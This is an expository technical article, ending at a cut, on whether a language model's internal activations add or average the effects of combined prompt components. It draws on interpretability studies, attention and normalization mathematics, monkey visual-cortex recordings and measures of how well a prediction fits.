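# Does a Language Model Average the Effects of Combined Inputs?

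## What does it mean for a composite's effect to be the mean of its parts' effects?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it runs, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone with access to the model's weights can record. Changing the text changes the activations. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have measured many such changes for one ingredient at a time, such as a persona named in the prompt or an instruction. Prompts in ordinary use combine several ingredients. One simple proposal is that their effects average, so that two ingredients together shift the activations by the mean of the shifts each causes alone. The more familiar proposal is that the shifts add. Most published tests examine addition, or a mixture whose weights the experimenter fits to the data, and readers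 can easily mistake the results of either kind of test for results about averaging.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Those vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of practically all current language models, a layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream; at any depth it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *From Approximation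 to Emergence* (2026) gives a simplified formula for one step, which in shorter notation is:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + a + m$$

Here $a$ and $m$ are the vectors that attention and the MLP add, and $h$ is a hidden state, the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A hidden state can be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

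The outputs of the layers add up by construction, but the effects of the inputs need not. A short technical note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, considers what happens when an experimenter adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state at one layer. Some layers later, the state is generally not the original state plus $v$, because every layer in between receives a different input, and the MLPs and rescaling steps respond to it nonlinearly. The same is true when a second word or instruction is added to the prompt. Addition and averaging are therefore both hypotheses about trained models, and we can't decide either from the architecture alone.

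### Effects and baselines

An effect is a change from a baseline, and it comes in two forms. The first is a vector. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied role prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, give advice", which combine a persona with a task. Each test took four prompts: one with both parts, one with only the persona, one with only the task and one with neither. The empty slots still need some words in them, so Xu filled them with "a thoughtful person" and a request for advice on a difficult decision. Write $h$ for the hidden state at a fixed layer and token position, $X$ for the persona, $Y$ for the task and $B$ for a baseline slot. The effects are then

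$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_{XY} = h_{XY} - h_{BB}$$

The second form is a single number, either the shift along one chosen direction or the change in one output score. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses the logit of a name that may or may not appear at each of two places in a sentence. If $z_{10}$ is the logit when the name appears only at the first place, and $z_{00}$ is the logit when it appears at neither, then the first mention's effect is $z_{10} - z_{00}$.

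Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured effects both as vectors and as numbers in one experiment. They wrote conversations that hint at a user's race, gender or age without stating it, and ended each with a request for five films. They compared each conversation with a matched one that contained neutral fillers instead of cues. The vector effect was the difference between the two conversations' hidden states at the last token of the request. One numerical measure was the distance between the plot summaries of the two sets of films. The mixed conversations had two cues from each of two dimensions. The single-dimension controls kept two cues from one dimension and replaced the others with fillers, so each dimension had the same number of cues alone as in combination.

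Distances may not add even when the underlying vectors do. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) give a small example from auditing models for bias in *LLM GerryMandering*. Relative to a Hindu man, a model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the two shifts simply add, a Muslim woman is at (3, 4), which is 5 points from the reference. Someone who added the distances would expect 7 and could mistake the shortfall for an interaction. Yan and colleagues' plot-summary score is also a distance, and they caution that their internal and external measures are not directly comparable.

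### The rules as formulas

Let $A$ and $B$ now stand for any two components of a composite input, and let $\Delta$ be an effect in either form.

| | Two components | $n$ components |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | $\Delta_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$ | $\Delta_{1 \ldots n} = \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i$ |
| Sum rule | $\Delta_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B$ | $\Delta_{1 \ldots n} = \sum_i \Delta_i$ |
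| Weighted linear combination | $\Delta_{AB} = \alpha\Delta_A + \beta\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_{1 \ldots n} = \sum_i w_i\Delta_i$ |
| Interaction term | $I = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$ | $I = \Delta_{1 \ldots n} - \sum_i \Delta_i$ |

The mean and sum rules have no free parameters, so measuring each component's effect alone is enough to determine their predictions. A weighted combination has free weights, and it becomes the mean rule when every weight is $1/n$ and the sum rule when every weight is 1. If a weighted combination fits well, that supports the mean rule only if the fitted weights are near $1/n$. Yan and colleagues fitted two weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, separately for each conversation and layer. For race and gender cues in Llama-3-8B, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, which is closer to exact addition (1) than to averaging (one half).

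Suppose an output has a score of 2 at baseline, 11 with $A$ alone and 6 with $B$ alone. The single effects are 9 and 4, so the mean rule predicts a joint effect of 6.5 and a score of 8.5, while the sum rule predicts a joint effect of 13 and a score of 15. Although $B$ raises the score on its own, adding it to $A$ lowers the score under the mean rule and raises it under the sum rule. This is because an average lies between its largest and smallest parts, so adding a weaker component to a stronger one reduces the effect.

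When the effects are vectors, the mean and the sum point the same way and differ only in length, by a factor of $n$. A measure that compares directions alone cannot separate them. (In the example from Rahul and colleagues, the mean rule would put the Muslim woman at (1.5, 2), 2.5 points out instead of 5.)

The interaction term is zero when effects add, so it can mislead a reader who wants to know whether they average. If the mean rule held perfectly in the worked case, the interaction term would be 6.5 − 13 = −6.5. In general, perfect averaging of $n$ components gives an interaction of $-\tfrac{n-1}{n}$ times the sum of the effects. Averaging therefore produces a clearly negative value, but so do many other processes, such as a score that levels off once one component has pushed it high enough. In *Copying Before Suppression* the interaction is $z_{11} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{00}$, and it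 is −1.250 for a model of 160 million parameters trained for the study and −0.335 for one of a billion. A name in both places gains less than the sum of its gains in each. Whether it gains the average depends on how large the two single effects were.

With more than two components, the interaction term also combines several effects. For three components, it includes what each of the three pairs does beyond its members' individual effects, plus whatever only the full trio does. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) separates these by fitting one model with only single-component terms and another that adds pair terms, then measuring how much the pair terms improve the prediction.

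### What an averaging model would look like under different baselines

The choice of baseline matters more than it may seem to. Start with the part that is harmless for the mean rule. Put hidden states back in place of effects, and the two-component rules become

$$\text{mean: } h_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_A + h_B), \qquad \text{sum: } h_{AB} = h_A + h_B - h_0$$

where $h_0$ is the baseline state. It drops out of the mean rule, so an experimenter can test that rule on raw hidden states. The sum rule needs it. Adding raw states counts everything they have in common twice.

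Whether the sum rule or the mean rule holds can depend on what fills the empty slot in the single-component inputs. For example, a model might average the contents of a two-slot prompt, with $A$ worth 18, $B$ worth 8 and a neutral filler worth 0. If the experimenter puts the filler in the unused slot, $A$ gives 9, $B$ gives 4 and the pair gives 13, so the sum rule holds exactly. If the experimenter deletes the unused slot instead, the same model gives 18 for $A$, 8 for $B$ and still 13 for the pair, so the mean rule holds exactly.

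The studies by Xu and by Yan and colleagues both used fillers. If effects add in such a design, that is evidence against the mean rule for the effects as measured there, but something inside the model might still average over slots. Regressions on people's attributes have a similar limit. The personas that Rahul and colleagues tested all have a gender, a religion and so on. Because no persona lacks a part, the fitted coefficients would absorb a constant factor of one half, and the regression could not detect it.

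Rahul and colleagues also define effects relative to the average over all personas, not to a neutral one. This baseline is legitimate, but it changes the scale of the interaction terms. In a balanced two-by-two design, a cell's interaction is a quarter of what it would be if the same data were analyzed with one cell as the reference. Interaction terms from studies with different baselines therefore can't be compared directly.

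### Kinds of composite

Tests of these rules differ in what they treat as "parts". In the oldest kind, the whole is a phrase and the parts are its words. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) includes a test of simple addition, which checks whether the vectors of the component words sum to the vector of the whole. It's hard to say what neutral filler could replace half a compound word, and a test on raw vectors in effect uses zero as its baseline.

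A persona plus a task is a composite of instructions. The four-prompt design suits such composites because the parts have separate slots and a neutral version of each is easy to write. Other operations on a prompt can also be combined. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares a chain-of-thought operation (asking for step-by-step reasoning), a repeat operation and the two together. It measures each effect as a shift in a vector of log-likelihoods, which represent how probable each of a set of responses is under a model, and the shifts roughly add.

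A prompt may also hold several worked examples of one task, from which the model infers what to do. Researchers can extract a vector that carries the task, called a task vector, from the model's hidden states. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that this vector is a linear combination of the examples, but does not specify the weights. *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024) does use equal weights, extracting a vector from each example separately and taking their arithmetic mean. Because the experimenter does the averaging, the method's success would show that the mean is a useful vector to feed a model, but not that a model shown all the examples at once computes that mean itself.

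The remaining kind of combination is made inside the model instead of in the prompt. An experimenter takes two steering vectors, each of which pushes the output towards some concept or trait, and adds both to a hidden state. The experimenter chooses whether to add their sum or their mean, so the combination at that layer is already known. The open question is whether, after the later layers, the output changes by the sum of the changes each vector causes alone, by their mean, or by neither.

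### Why interpretability researchers care

Much of interpretability rests on the hope that a hidden state comes apart into pieces. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a representation in which each feature of the input has its own direction, and several active features appear as the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. They call the general property decomposability and regard it as what lets a person reason about a model without holding all of it in mind. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, states the additive version for any number of concepts:

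$$x(s) = \phi_1(z_1) + \cdots + \phi_m(z_m) + \eta(\xi)$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of concept $i$, $\phi_i$ turns that value into a vector, and $\eta(\xi)$ covers everything else in the input. Modell treats this formula as a hypothesis. It applies to concepts the model has already computed, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Two features could therefore add perfectly even if two phrases in a prompt do not, because one phrase could change which features the other activates.

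Either the mean rule or the sum rule would reduce the number of experiments needed. Ma and colleagues worked with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a hidden state into many candidate features, and selected 16 active features for each prompt. Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets. If either rule held, 16 single-feature measurements and a baseline would be enough to predict the effects of all of them. In their main experiments, which covered 18 pairings of a model with a behaviour, a formula with only single-feature terms ranked unseen subsets in nearly the right order, with an average Spearman rank correlation (a score from −1 to 1 for agreement in order) of 0.978. This is encouraging for single-concept work, but they fitted the terms to 256 measured combinations per prompt. The result therefore shows that some weighted combination does well, but not that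 testing each feature only by itself would have given the right weights.

Under the mean rule, adding irrelevant concepts also weakens the measured effect of a relevant one. If concept $A$ has an effect of 9 along some direction and concept $B$ has none, the reading when both are present is 9 under the sum rule but 4.5 under the mean rule. With nine irrelevant concepts instead of one, the mean rule gives 0.9, so a detector calibrated on single-concept prompts would miss $A$ in a prompt that combines many concepts.

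If no rule predicts a combination's effect from the effects of its parts, each combination needs its own test, and the number of tests grows quickly. Six identity attributes gave Rahul and colleagues 738 pairs of values to check in each of 13 open models. On average, they detected a departure from the additive prediction in only 3.0% of the pairs, but no one could have identified those pairs from the single effects. The main sample also had too little data to reveal an interaction between caste and class, which a separate experiment with altered personas found in 12 of the 13 models.

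## Why might a transformer average, and why might it add?

A transformer might add the effects of combined inputs because its layers write to the residual stream by adding. It might average them because it also divides by totals, in attention and in normalization. Many neurons in the brain respond to two objects with about the average of their responses to each, and the usual explanation is that the brain divides a neuron's input by a total.

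### Averaging in visual cortex

In *Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo (2005) recorded single neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of three monkeys. This region is the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects, and its neurons fire more for some shapes than for others. While a monkey looked at a central point, objects appeared for 100 milliseconds at a time, alone or in groups. When an object appeared alone, the other positions stayed blank.

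For the 79 neurons that responded to at least one object, Zoccolan and colleagues plotted the firing rate for each pair of objects against the sum of the rates for the two objects shown alone. Addition would give a slope of 1, and averaging would give 0.5. The fitted slope was 0.55. For triplets, which they tested on 48 of the neurons, the slope was 0.37, close to the one third that averaging predicts.

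The correlation behind the first of those slopes was 0.92, but that alone does not establish averaging. Pair responses also correlated at 0.91 with the larger of the two single responses, so the data would fit nearly as well if neurons simply ignored the weaker object. To distinguish the two, the experimenters selected pairs in which the response to the weaker object was less than half the response to the stronger one. If neurons averaged, a typical pair response would be about 0.68 times the response to the stronger object. If they ignored the weaker object, the ratio would be 1. The observed median was 0.7. Even an object that produced no measurable response alone reduced the response to an object that did.

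Individual neurons were less tidy than the population. Among the 34 most selective, averaging explained a median of 63% of the variance that wasn't noise. A line with a free slope and intercept explained 67%, so a different common weight would have helped very little. (That line still gave both objects the same weight, so it didn't test unequal ones.)

A monkey might also have attended to one object on half the trials and to the other on the rest, which would produce an average across trials even if no neuron averaged the two. Spike counts should then have varied more from trial to trial, with a variance 1.24 times the mean, but the observed ratio was 1.05. A similar ambiguity can arise with language models. If half of the sampled responses follow one instruction and half follow the other, their mean score will suggest averaging even though no single response averages the two instructions.

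Later recordings narrowed the claim. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, chose a patch of the same cortex where most neurons prefer faces. When they showed a face with some other object, the neurons in most layouts responded roughly as if the face were alone. Two faces, one above the other, did give something close to averaging: the neurons' tuning to each face had 0.45 and 0.58 of its usual strength. With two faces side by side, the neurons followed the face on the opposite side from the recorded hemisphere and all but ignored the other. Bao and Tsao explained all of this with one formula:

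$$R = \frac{A\,w_1c_1 + B\,w_2c_2}{w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \sigma}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the neuron's responses to each object alone at high contrast, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the objects' contrasts, $w_1$ and $w_2$ reflect how strongly each object drives the neighbouring neurons, and $\sigma$ is a constant. If the two products $wc$ are equal and $\sigma$ is negligible, $R$ is the mean of $A$ and $B$. If the first product is much larger than the second, $R$ is close to $A$. If $\sigma$ is much larger than both products, the second object hardly changes the denominator, so the formula produces addition. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023) found in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* that the strength of the division also differs between neurons in mice.

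Artificial networks that classify images fall between averaging and adding. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, tested AlexNet and VGG-16, which have no attention layers. He used four images in an upper position and four others in a lower one, and recorded each unit's response to every image alone and to all 16 pairs. The responses to pairs were more scattered than those of the monkeys' neurons and typically lay between the mean and the sum. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, measured slopes of 0.60 for two objects and 0.42 for three in a late layer of VGG-16, also a little above averaging.

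Jacob and colleagues also tried VGG-16 with random, untrained weights, and it gave a perfect slope of 0.5. This happened because any two images produced almost the same response (the correlation was 0.98). If $A$, $B$ and the pair all give the same response, the pair's response is trivially the mean of the other two. Raw hidden states in a language model can also have a large common part, so an averaging prediction that misses a raw state by only a small fraction of its length is weak evidence for averaging. The error should be compared with the size of the effects.

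### Attention divides by a total

Attention assigns a score to every token it reads from. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights and divides each by their total, so that they sum to one. The output is the weighted average of one vector per token. Whether the effects of combined inputs also average depends on which other vectors are included in that average.

The following calculation is an illustration for one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer), not a measurement of any model. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ each have weight $e$ before the division, and the rest of the context has total weight $s$. Let $v_A$, $v_B$ and $v_0$ be the vectors that the head reads from $A$, from $B$ and, on average, from the rest. If the experimenter deletes whichever component is absent, the head's output at baseline is just $v_0$, and with $A$ alone it is

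$$\frac{e\,v_A + s\,v_0}{e+s}$$

Subtracting $v_0$ gives the effect of $A$, and the same steps give the effect of the pair:

$$\Delta_A = \frac{e}{e+s}(v_A - v_0), \qquad \Delta_{AB} = \frac{e}{2e+s}\big[(v_A - v_0) + (v_B - v_0)\big]$$

The two formulas have the same numerators, and only the denominator changes when the second component arrives. The pair's effect is therefore a fixed fraction of the sum of the single effects:

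$$\frac{\Delta_{AB}}{\Delta_A + \Delta_B} = \frac{e+s}{2e+s}$$

With $s = 0$ the fraction is one half, as in the mean rule. No context then supplies a baseline, but the mean rule works without one because the outputs themselves average. As $s$ grows, the fraction approaches 1, as in the sum rule. For $n$ components the fraction is $(e+s)/(ne+s)$, and the mean rule corresponds to $1/n$.

| Weight of the rest of the context | Fraction of the sum, 2 components | Fraction of the sum, 10 components |
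|---|---|---|
| $s = 0$ | 0.50 (the mean) | 0.10 (the mean) |
| $s = e$ | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| $s = 9e$ | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| $s = 99e$ | 0.99 | 0.92 |

When the context has nine times the weight of one component, the combined effect of two components is nearly the sum of their separate effects, but the combined effect of ten is only about half the sum. An experimenter who tested only pairs could reasonably conclude that effects add in this head, and would then badly overestimate the effect of longer lists. Real prompts usually contain text besides the components under test, so I expect $s$ to be well above zero in most of them and, as far as this mechanism goes, the effects of pairs to be closer to the sum than to the mean.

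The fraction has the same form as the formula for face neurons, with $s$ in place of $\sigma$. In both, unequal weights move the result toward the input with more weight. If $A$ has nine times the weight of $B$ and nothing else is present, the head's output is $0.9v_A + 0.1v_B$. This is still an average, but not the equal-weight average the mean rule predicts.

The calculation also assumes that the attention weights stay fixed, which is its most doubtful assumption. A token's attention score depends on its own vector and on the vector of the token attending to it. After the first layer, $B$ can change either vector, so $A$ may have a different weight when $B$ is present than when $A$ appears alone.

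### How a filler can turn the mean into the sum

Now suppose that the experimenter keeps the empty slot and puts a neutral filler in it, and that the filler also has weight $e$. The total is then $2e+s$ in every condition. Writing $v_F$ for the filler's vector, the effects are

$$\Delta_A = \frac{e}{2e+s}(v_A - v_F), \qquad \Delta_{AB} = \frac{e}{2e+s}\big[(v_A - v_F) + (v_B - v_F)\big]$$

For any value of $s$, the pair's effect exactly equals the sum of the single effects. The head is unchanged and its softmax still divides by a total, but that total is now the same in every condition. The earlier two-slot example, where a filler turned averaging into addition, is the case $s = 0$.

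The exact result depends on the filler attracting as much attention as the component it replaces. If the filler has weight $g$ instead, and its vector is the same as that of the rest of the context, the fraction becomes

$$\frac{e+g+s}{2e+s}$$

With no other context, a filler with half a component's weight gives 0.75, midway between the mean and the sum. A filler with twice a component's weight gives 1.5, more than the sum. Experimenters generally choose fillers for their neutral meaning, but a neutral phrase can draw much more or much less attention than the words it replaces. Running the same composite once with fillers and once with the slots deleted would show how much of a result comes from the fillers' weight.

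### Normalization also divides

The second division rescales whole vectors. In most current transformers, each attention or MLP step operates on a normalized copy of the hidden state, and the model normalizes the state once more before computing its logits. The two common methods are RMS norm, which divides a vector by a measure of its length, and LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries before dividing. Apart from scaling factors learned in training, both produce a vector of roughly fixed length, however long the original was.

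Dividing the hidden state by its length can give a result between the sum and the mean. Suppose $A$ and $B$ contribute shifts of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the hidden state contains nothing else. With $A$ alone, the state has length 1, so dividing changes nothing. With both, the state has length $\sqrt{2}$, so dividing shrinks each shift to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, of its size alone. The sum rule would leave each shift at full size, and the mean rule would halve it.

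Other content weakens the shrinkage, as it does in attention. If the state also contains a vector of length $r$ at right angles to both shifts, each shift in the pair keeps this fraction of its single size:

$$\sqrt{\frac{r^2+1}{r^2+2}}$$

That is 0.82 when $r = 1$ and 0.95 when $r = 3$. The shifts from one component are often small compared with the whole hidden state, and then normalization alone should leave the effects close to additive.

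The result also depends on the angle between the shifts. If they point the same way and nothing else is present, the normalized state is the same for two components as for one, as the mean rule predicts. If they are 120 degrees apart, the combined vector has length 1 again, so normalization shrinks neither shift and the sum rule holds. A single network could therefore appear to average similar concepts and add dissimilar ones through the same mechanism.

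Normalization keeps a vector's direction but discards most of its length, so it can also hide whether the model averaged or added two shifts earlier. If the state contains nothing else, the mean and the sum of the shifts look identical after normalization. An experiment's result can therefore depend on whether the experimenter records the hidden state before or after this step.

### Averaging inside, adding at the output

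*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) found both kinds of division in trained models. Its 45 transformers are tiny, with two layers and 4,051 parameters each. The training text consists of triplets of tokens in random order. Each triplet has a "parent", which is equally likely to be plus or minus, and two "children", which each match the parent with probability $p$. The triplets come from three contexts, each with its own six tokens and its own $p$ (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

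In this task, the correct prediction for the parent follows the sum rule. After one child, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) for the parent's value should favour the child's value by $\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. After two children, the log-odds should be $2\lambda$ in favour of their shared value if they agree, and zero if they disagree. With $p = 0.8$, the odds are 4 to 1 after one child and 16 to 1 after two that agree.

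Mohammadpour and Franke first examined the residual stream just after the one attention layer that matters in each model. They fitted the state after two tokens as a constant plus one term for each token, and this left almost nothing unexplained. The fit shows that neither token's contribution depends on the other. Like the regressions on personas, though, it can't distinguish averaging from addition, because every state in it had two tokens. They therefore compared the size of each term with that of the state for the same token alone. Addition would give a ratio of 1 and averaging 0.5, and the average measured ratio was between 0.54 and 0.57 in every context. The comparison treats attention and the skip connection (the path that carries a token's own vector past the layer) as one block, so it doesn't show how much of the averaging comes from softmax alone.

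If the state holds only an average, two agreeing children should look no more convincing than one. In the direction that represents the parent's value, that is what happens: a second, agreeing child leaves the state about where it was. Yet the log-odds at the output still rise. Mohammadpour and Franke split this gain into two factors:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{N_2}{N_1} \times \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

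$N$ measures how far the layers' combined output points towards the right parent token before the final normalization, and $\sigma$ is the number that this normalization divides by. The subscripts give the number of children. The first factor is the part of the gain that the layers write into the residual stream, and the second comes from normalization, which accounted for most of the gain.

A transformer that averages its inputs can still add their evidence, because averaging shortens the state. Each token's vector has a part that identifies which of the three variables it is, and a smaller part for its value. The three identity parts sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third, and the identity part of the state halves in length when the second token arrives. The value part keeps its length if the two tokens' values agree. The final LayerNorm then divides by a smaller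 number, which makes the value part larger. The evidence would exactly double if the identity part made up the whole length of the state.

An intervention supports this account. When Mohammadpour and Franke added a fixed amount along the value direction, the parent's log-odds moved further after two children than after one, by about the factor that normalization predicts. The mechanism is imperfect in the one context per model where the model was never trained to predict the parent after both children. There the log-odds were right after one child but fell short of $2\lambda$ after two, and the state had shrunk by only 67% as much as in the other contexts.

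These models appear to average if you measure only their hidden states, but to do something much closer to adding if you measure only log-odds. I think this is the most useful lesson for tests on larger models, though Mohammadpour and Franke caution that their results don't transfer directly to those models. The mechanism relies on a vocabulary of 19 tokens and on identity vectors that cancel neatly, and it's unclear how often anything similar happens in ordinary text.

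### Additive updates do not make a linear model

The remaining argument for the sum rule is that every layer adds its output to the residual stream. But *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that these outputs change with the input, so the effects of combined inputs need not add.

The note supports this with a comparison to a network without residual connections, where each layer replaces the previous vector instead of adding to it. That network's last state is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the rest. If being a weighted sum of layer outputs were enough for linearity, every such network would be linear.

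Attention and normalization both break linearity by dividing, as in the calculations above. The feed-forward layers, or MLPs, break it in a different way. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Take the simplest common function, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. (Many models use smoother relatives of it.) What a single unit does with two components depends on where its input starts:

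- If the input is 3 at baseline, $A$ adds 1 and $B$ adds 2, it stays positive throughout. The effects are 1 and 2 alone and 3 together, so they add.
- If the input is 1 at baseline and each component subtracts 1, the output falls to zero with either component and can't fall further with both. The effects are −1, −1 and −1, which happens to match the mean rule exactly.
- If the input is −1 at baseline and each component adds 0.8, neither has any effect alone, but together they bring the input to 0.6 and switch the unit on. The mean and the sum of the single effects are both zero, so both rules miss it.

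A layer contains many such units, each with its own starting point, and later layers receive their combined output. Effects small enough to leave most units on the same side of zero should roughly add, but larger ones may not. The third kind of unit also lets a model represent a combination as something more than its parts. Flat regions also matter when experimenters add vectors to hidden states, because an added vector has little effect there until it is large enough to cross a threshold.

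Addition may still work in practice. The note acknowledges that adding a vector to the residual stream often changes a model's behaviour in roughly the intended way, and suggests that residual connections may make functions with this property easier to learn. If so, a model would acquire additivity in training, and how much it acquires could vary between models, layers and kinds of input.

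## What does the rule predict, and how is its fit measured?

If trained models acquire additivity to different degrees, we have to measure a given model to know which rule it follows. The test requires inputs for which the rules make different predictions, and a score that changes when the prediction does. But researchers often choose scores that are exactly equal for the mean rule and the sum rule.

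### Inputs that separate the rules

A model might instead follow a stronger-part rule, under which a composite's effect equals the largest of its components' effects. Bao and Tsao found both this behaviour and weighted averaging in single neurons, depending on the objects and their layout. The table shows what each rule predicts when component $A$ has an effect of 6.

| Input | Mean rule | Sum rule | Stronger-part rule |
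|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ stated twice | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| $A$ with a neutral component (effect 0) | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| $A$ with a weaker component (effect 2) | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| $A$ with two other components of effect 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

Adding a weaker component is the most useful single test, because averaging, addition and the stronger-part rule each predict a different result. Repeating a component can't distinguish averaging from the stronger-part rule, and adding a neutral component can't distinguish addition from the stronger-part rule. The neutral test also requires a single-component prompt that omits the second slot, because a filler there can make averaging look like addition.

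The effect can grow with the number of equal components under some kinds of averaging as well as under the sum rule, so growth alone doesn't distinguish them. Psychologists met this problem when they studied how people combine adjectives into an impression of a person. Birnbaum (1974) writes out the simple linear models with a term for the initial impression, which is what someone would think of the person with no information. This term works like the rest of the context in an attention head. If it has the same weight as one adjective, the effects of one, two and three equal adjectives are in the ratio 1 : 1.33 : 1.5, whereas the sum rule predicts 1 : 2 : 3 and the plain mean rule predicts 1 : 1 : 1. An experimenter therefore has to measure how fast the effect grows.

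Language models show a similar discount when one message follows another. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) used 300 arithmetic items per model to measure how far messages moved the model's margin for an answer. Each model received one message, two different messages in both orders, and one message repeated. A second message that agreed with the first moved the margin less than the first had. The interaction term for two different messages was negative and proportional to the first message's shift, with a slope between −0.39 and −0.71 depending on the model.

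The sum rule predicts a slope of zero, which doesn't match the observed slopes. The mean rule predicts −0.5, which is inside the observed range, but it also predicts −0.5 for the second message's shift. In the study's account, the second message acts on whatever margin the first has produced, so only the first is discounted. Converted to weights, the observed slopes leave the first message with 29% to 61% of its effect and the second with all of it. Later messages did weigh more in the data, which fits unequal weights better than an equal-weight mean.

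When composites differ in size, their ranking alone can distinguish adding from averaging. *Averaging versus adding as a stimulus-combination rule in impression formation* (Anderson, 1965) compared the two rules, and *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation* (Rosnow, 1970) used pairs of income sets in which one set had the higher total and the other the higher mean. Participants judged which set meant higher economic status. They used the total when the incomes belonged to one person or one family, and the mean when the incomes belonged to different members of a group.

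The same design works for a language model, because only the mean rule ranks a strong component alone above the same component paired with a weaker one of the same sign. But whether incomes should be added depends on the question, so a model that understood both versions would appear to switch rules, as the participants did, and its output scores would be weak evidence of how its activations combine.

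A one-sided test for vectors compares their lengths. The mean of two vectors is never longer than the longer of the two, so a composite that lies farther from the baseline than either component is evidence against averaging, provided that noise hasn't added the extra length. Auditors of biased models use the same comparison to detect interactions, reporting one when people with two attributes are farther from the reference than people with either attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues prove that two purely additive effects of equal length meet this criterion whenever the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. The criterion is therefore a poor test for interactions, though it can still rule out averaging.

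### Scores that change with the prediction, and scores that do not

Suppose an experiment produces $N$ composites, each with a predicted effect $p_i$ and an observed effect $o_i$. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the components' single effects. For vector effects, $p$ and $o$ are one predicted vector and one observed vector.

| Measure | Formula | If every prediction doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | $\rho = 1 - \dfrac{6\sum d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$ | Unchanged |
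| Cosine similarity | $\dfrac{p \cdot o}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert o\rVert}$ | Unchanged |
| Mean absolute error | $\dfrac{1}{N}\sum \lvert p_i - o_i\rvert$ | Changes |
| Relative residual norm | $\dfrac{\lVert o - p\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}$ | Changes |
| Fitted slope | $b = \dfrac{\sum s_i o_i}{\sum s_i^2}$ | Does not apply: always uses the sums |

The first formula assumes no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between a composite's predicted and observed ranks. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The relative residual norm is the length of the difference between the predicted and observed effects, divided by the length of the observed effect. The fitted slope is the multiplier that best turns summed effects into observed ones, so it is 1 under addition and $1/n$ under averaging of $n$ components.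 KL divergence can measure the error in predictions of a whole next-token distribution.

When every composite has $n$ components, the two rules' predictions differ only by the factor $n$, which changes neither their order nor any vector's direction. The two rules therefore have the same Spearman correlation, cosine and sign match (the share of effects whose direction a prediction gets right), whatever the data. *Building an Atlas of Social Experiments* (2026), which predicts treatment effects in experiments on people, reports sign match and Spearman correlation along with two measures of error, and this combination would distinguish the rules.

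Estimates can have a high rank correlation with measured values and still be far too large or too small. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that two language model agents assign to recorded actions to estimate how differently the agents would behave, without running them. The paper also measures the difference directly for 28 pairs of models. One version of the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the direct measurement but was typically 7.5 times too large, and another had a rank correlation of 0.94 but was typically 74 times too large. The paper therefore uses the estimates only for ordering.

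Ma and colleagues prove that a prediction that leaves only a small share of the variance unexplained must also put most composites in the right order, at least where the differences between them are large. Good ordering doesn't guarantee that the predicted sizes are accurate, so a study that can report only one kind of score should report the error.

Cosines tend to look better than they are. Suppose an observed vector has length 1 and its cosine with the prediction is 0.9. If the experimenter stretches or shrinks the prediction to fit as well as possible, the remaining miss has length

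$$\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} = 0.436$$

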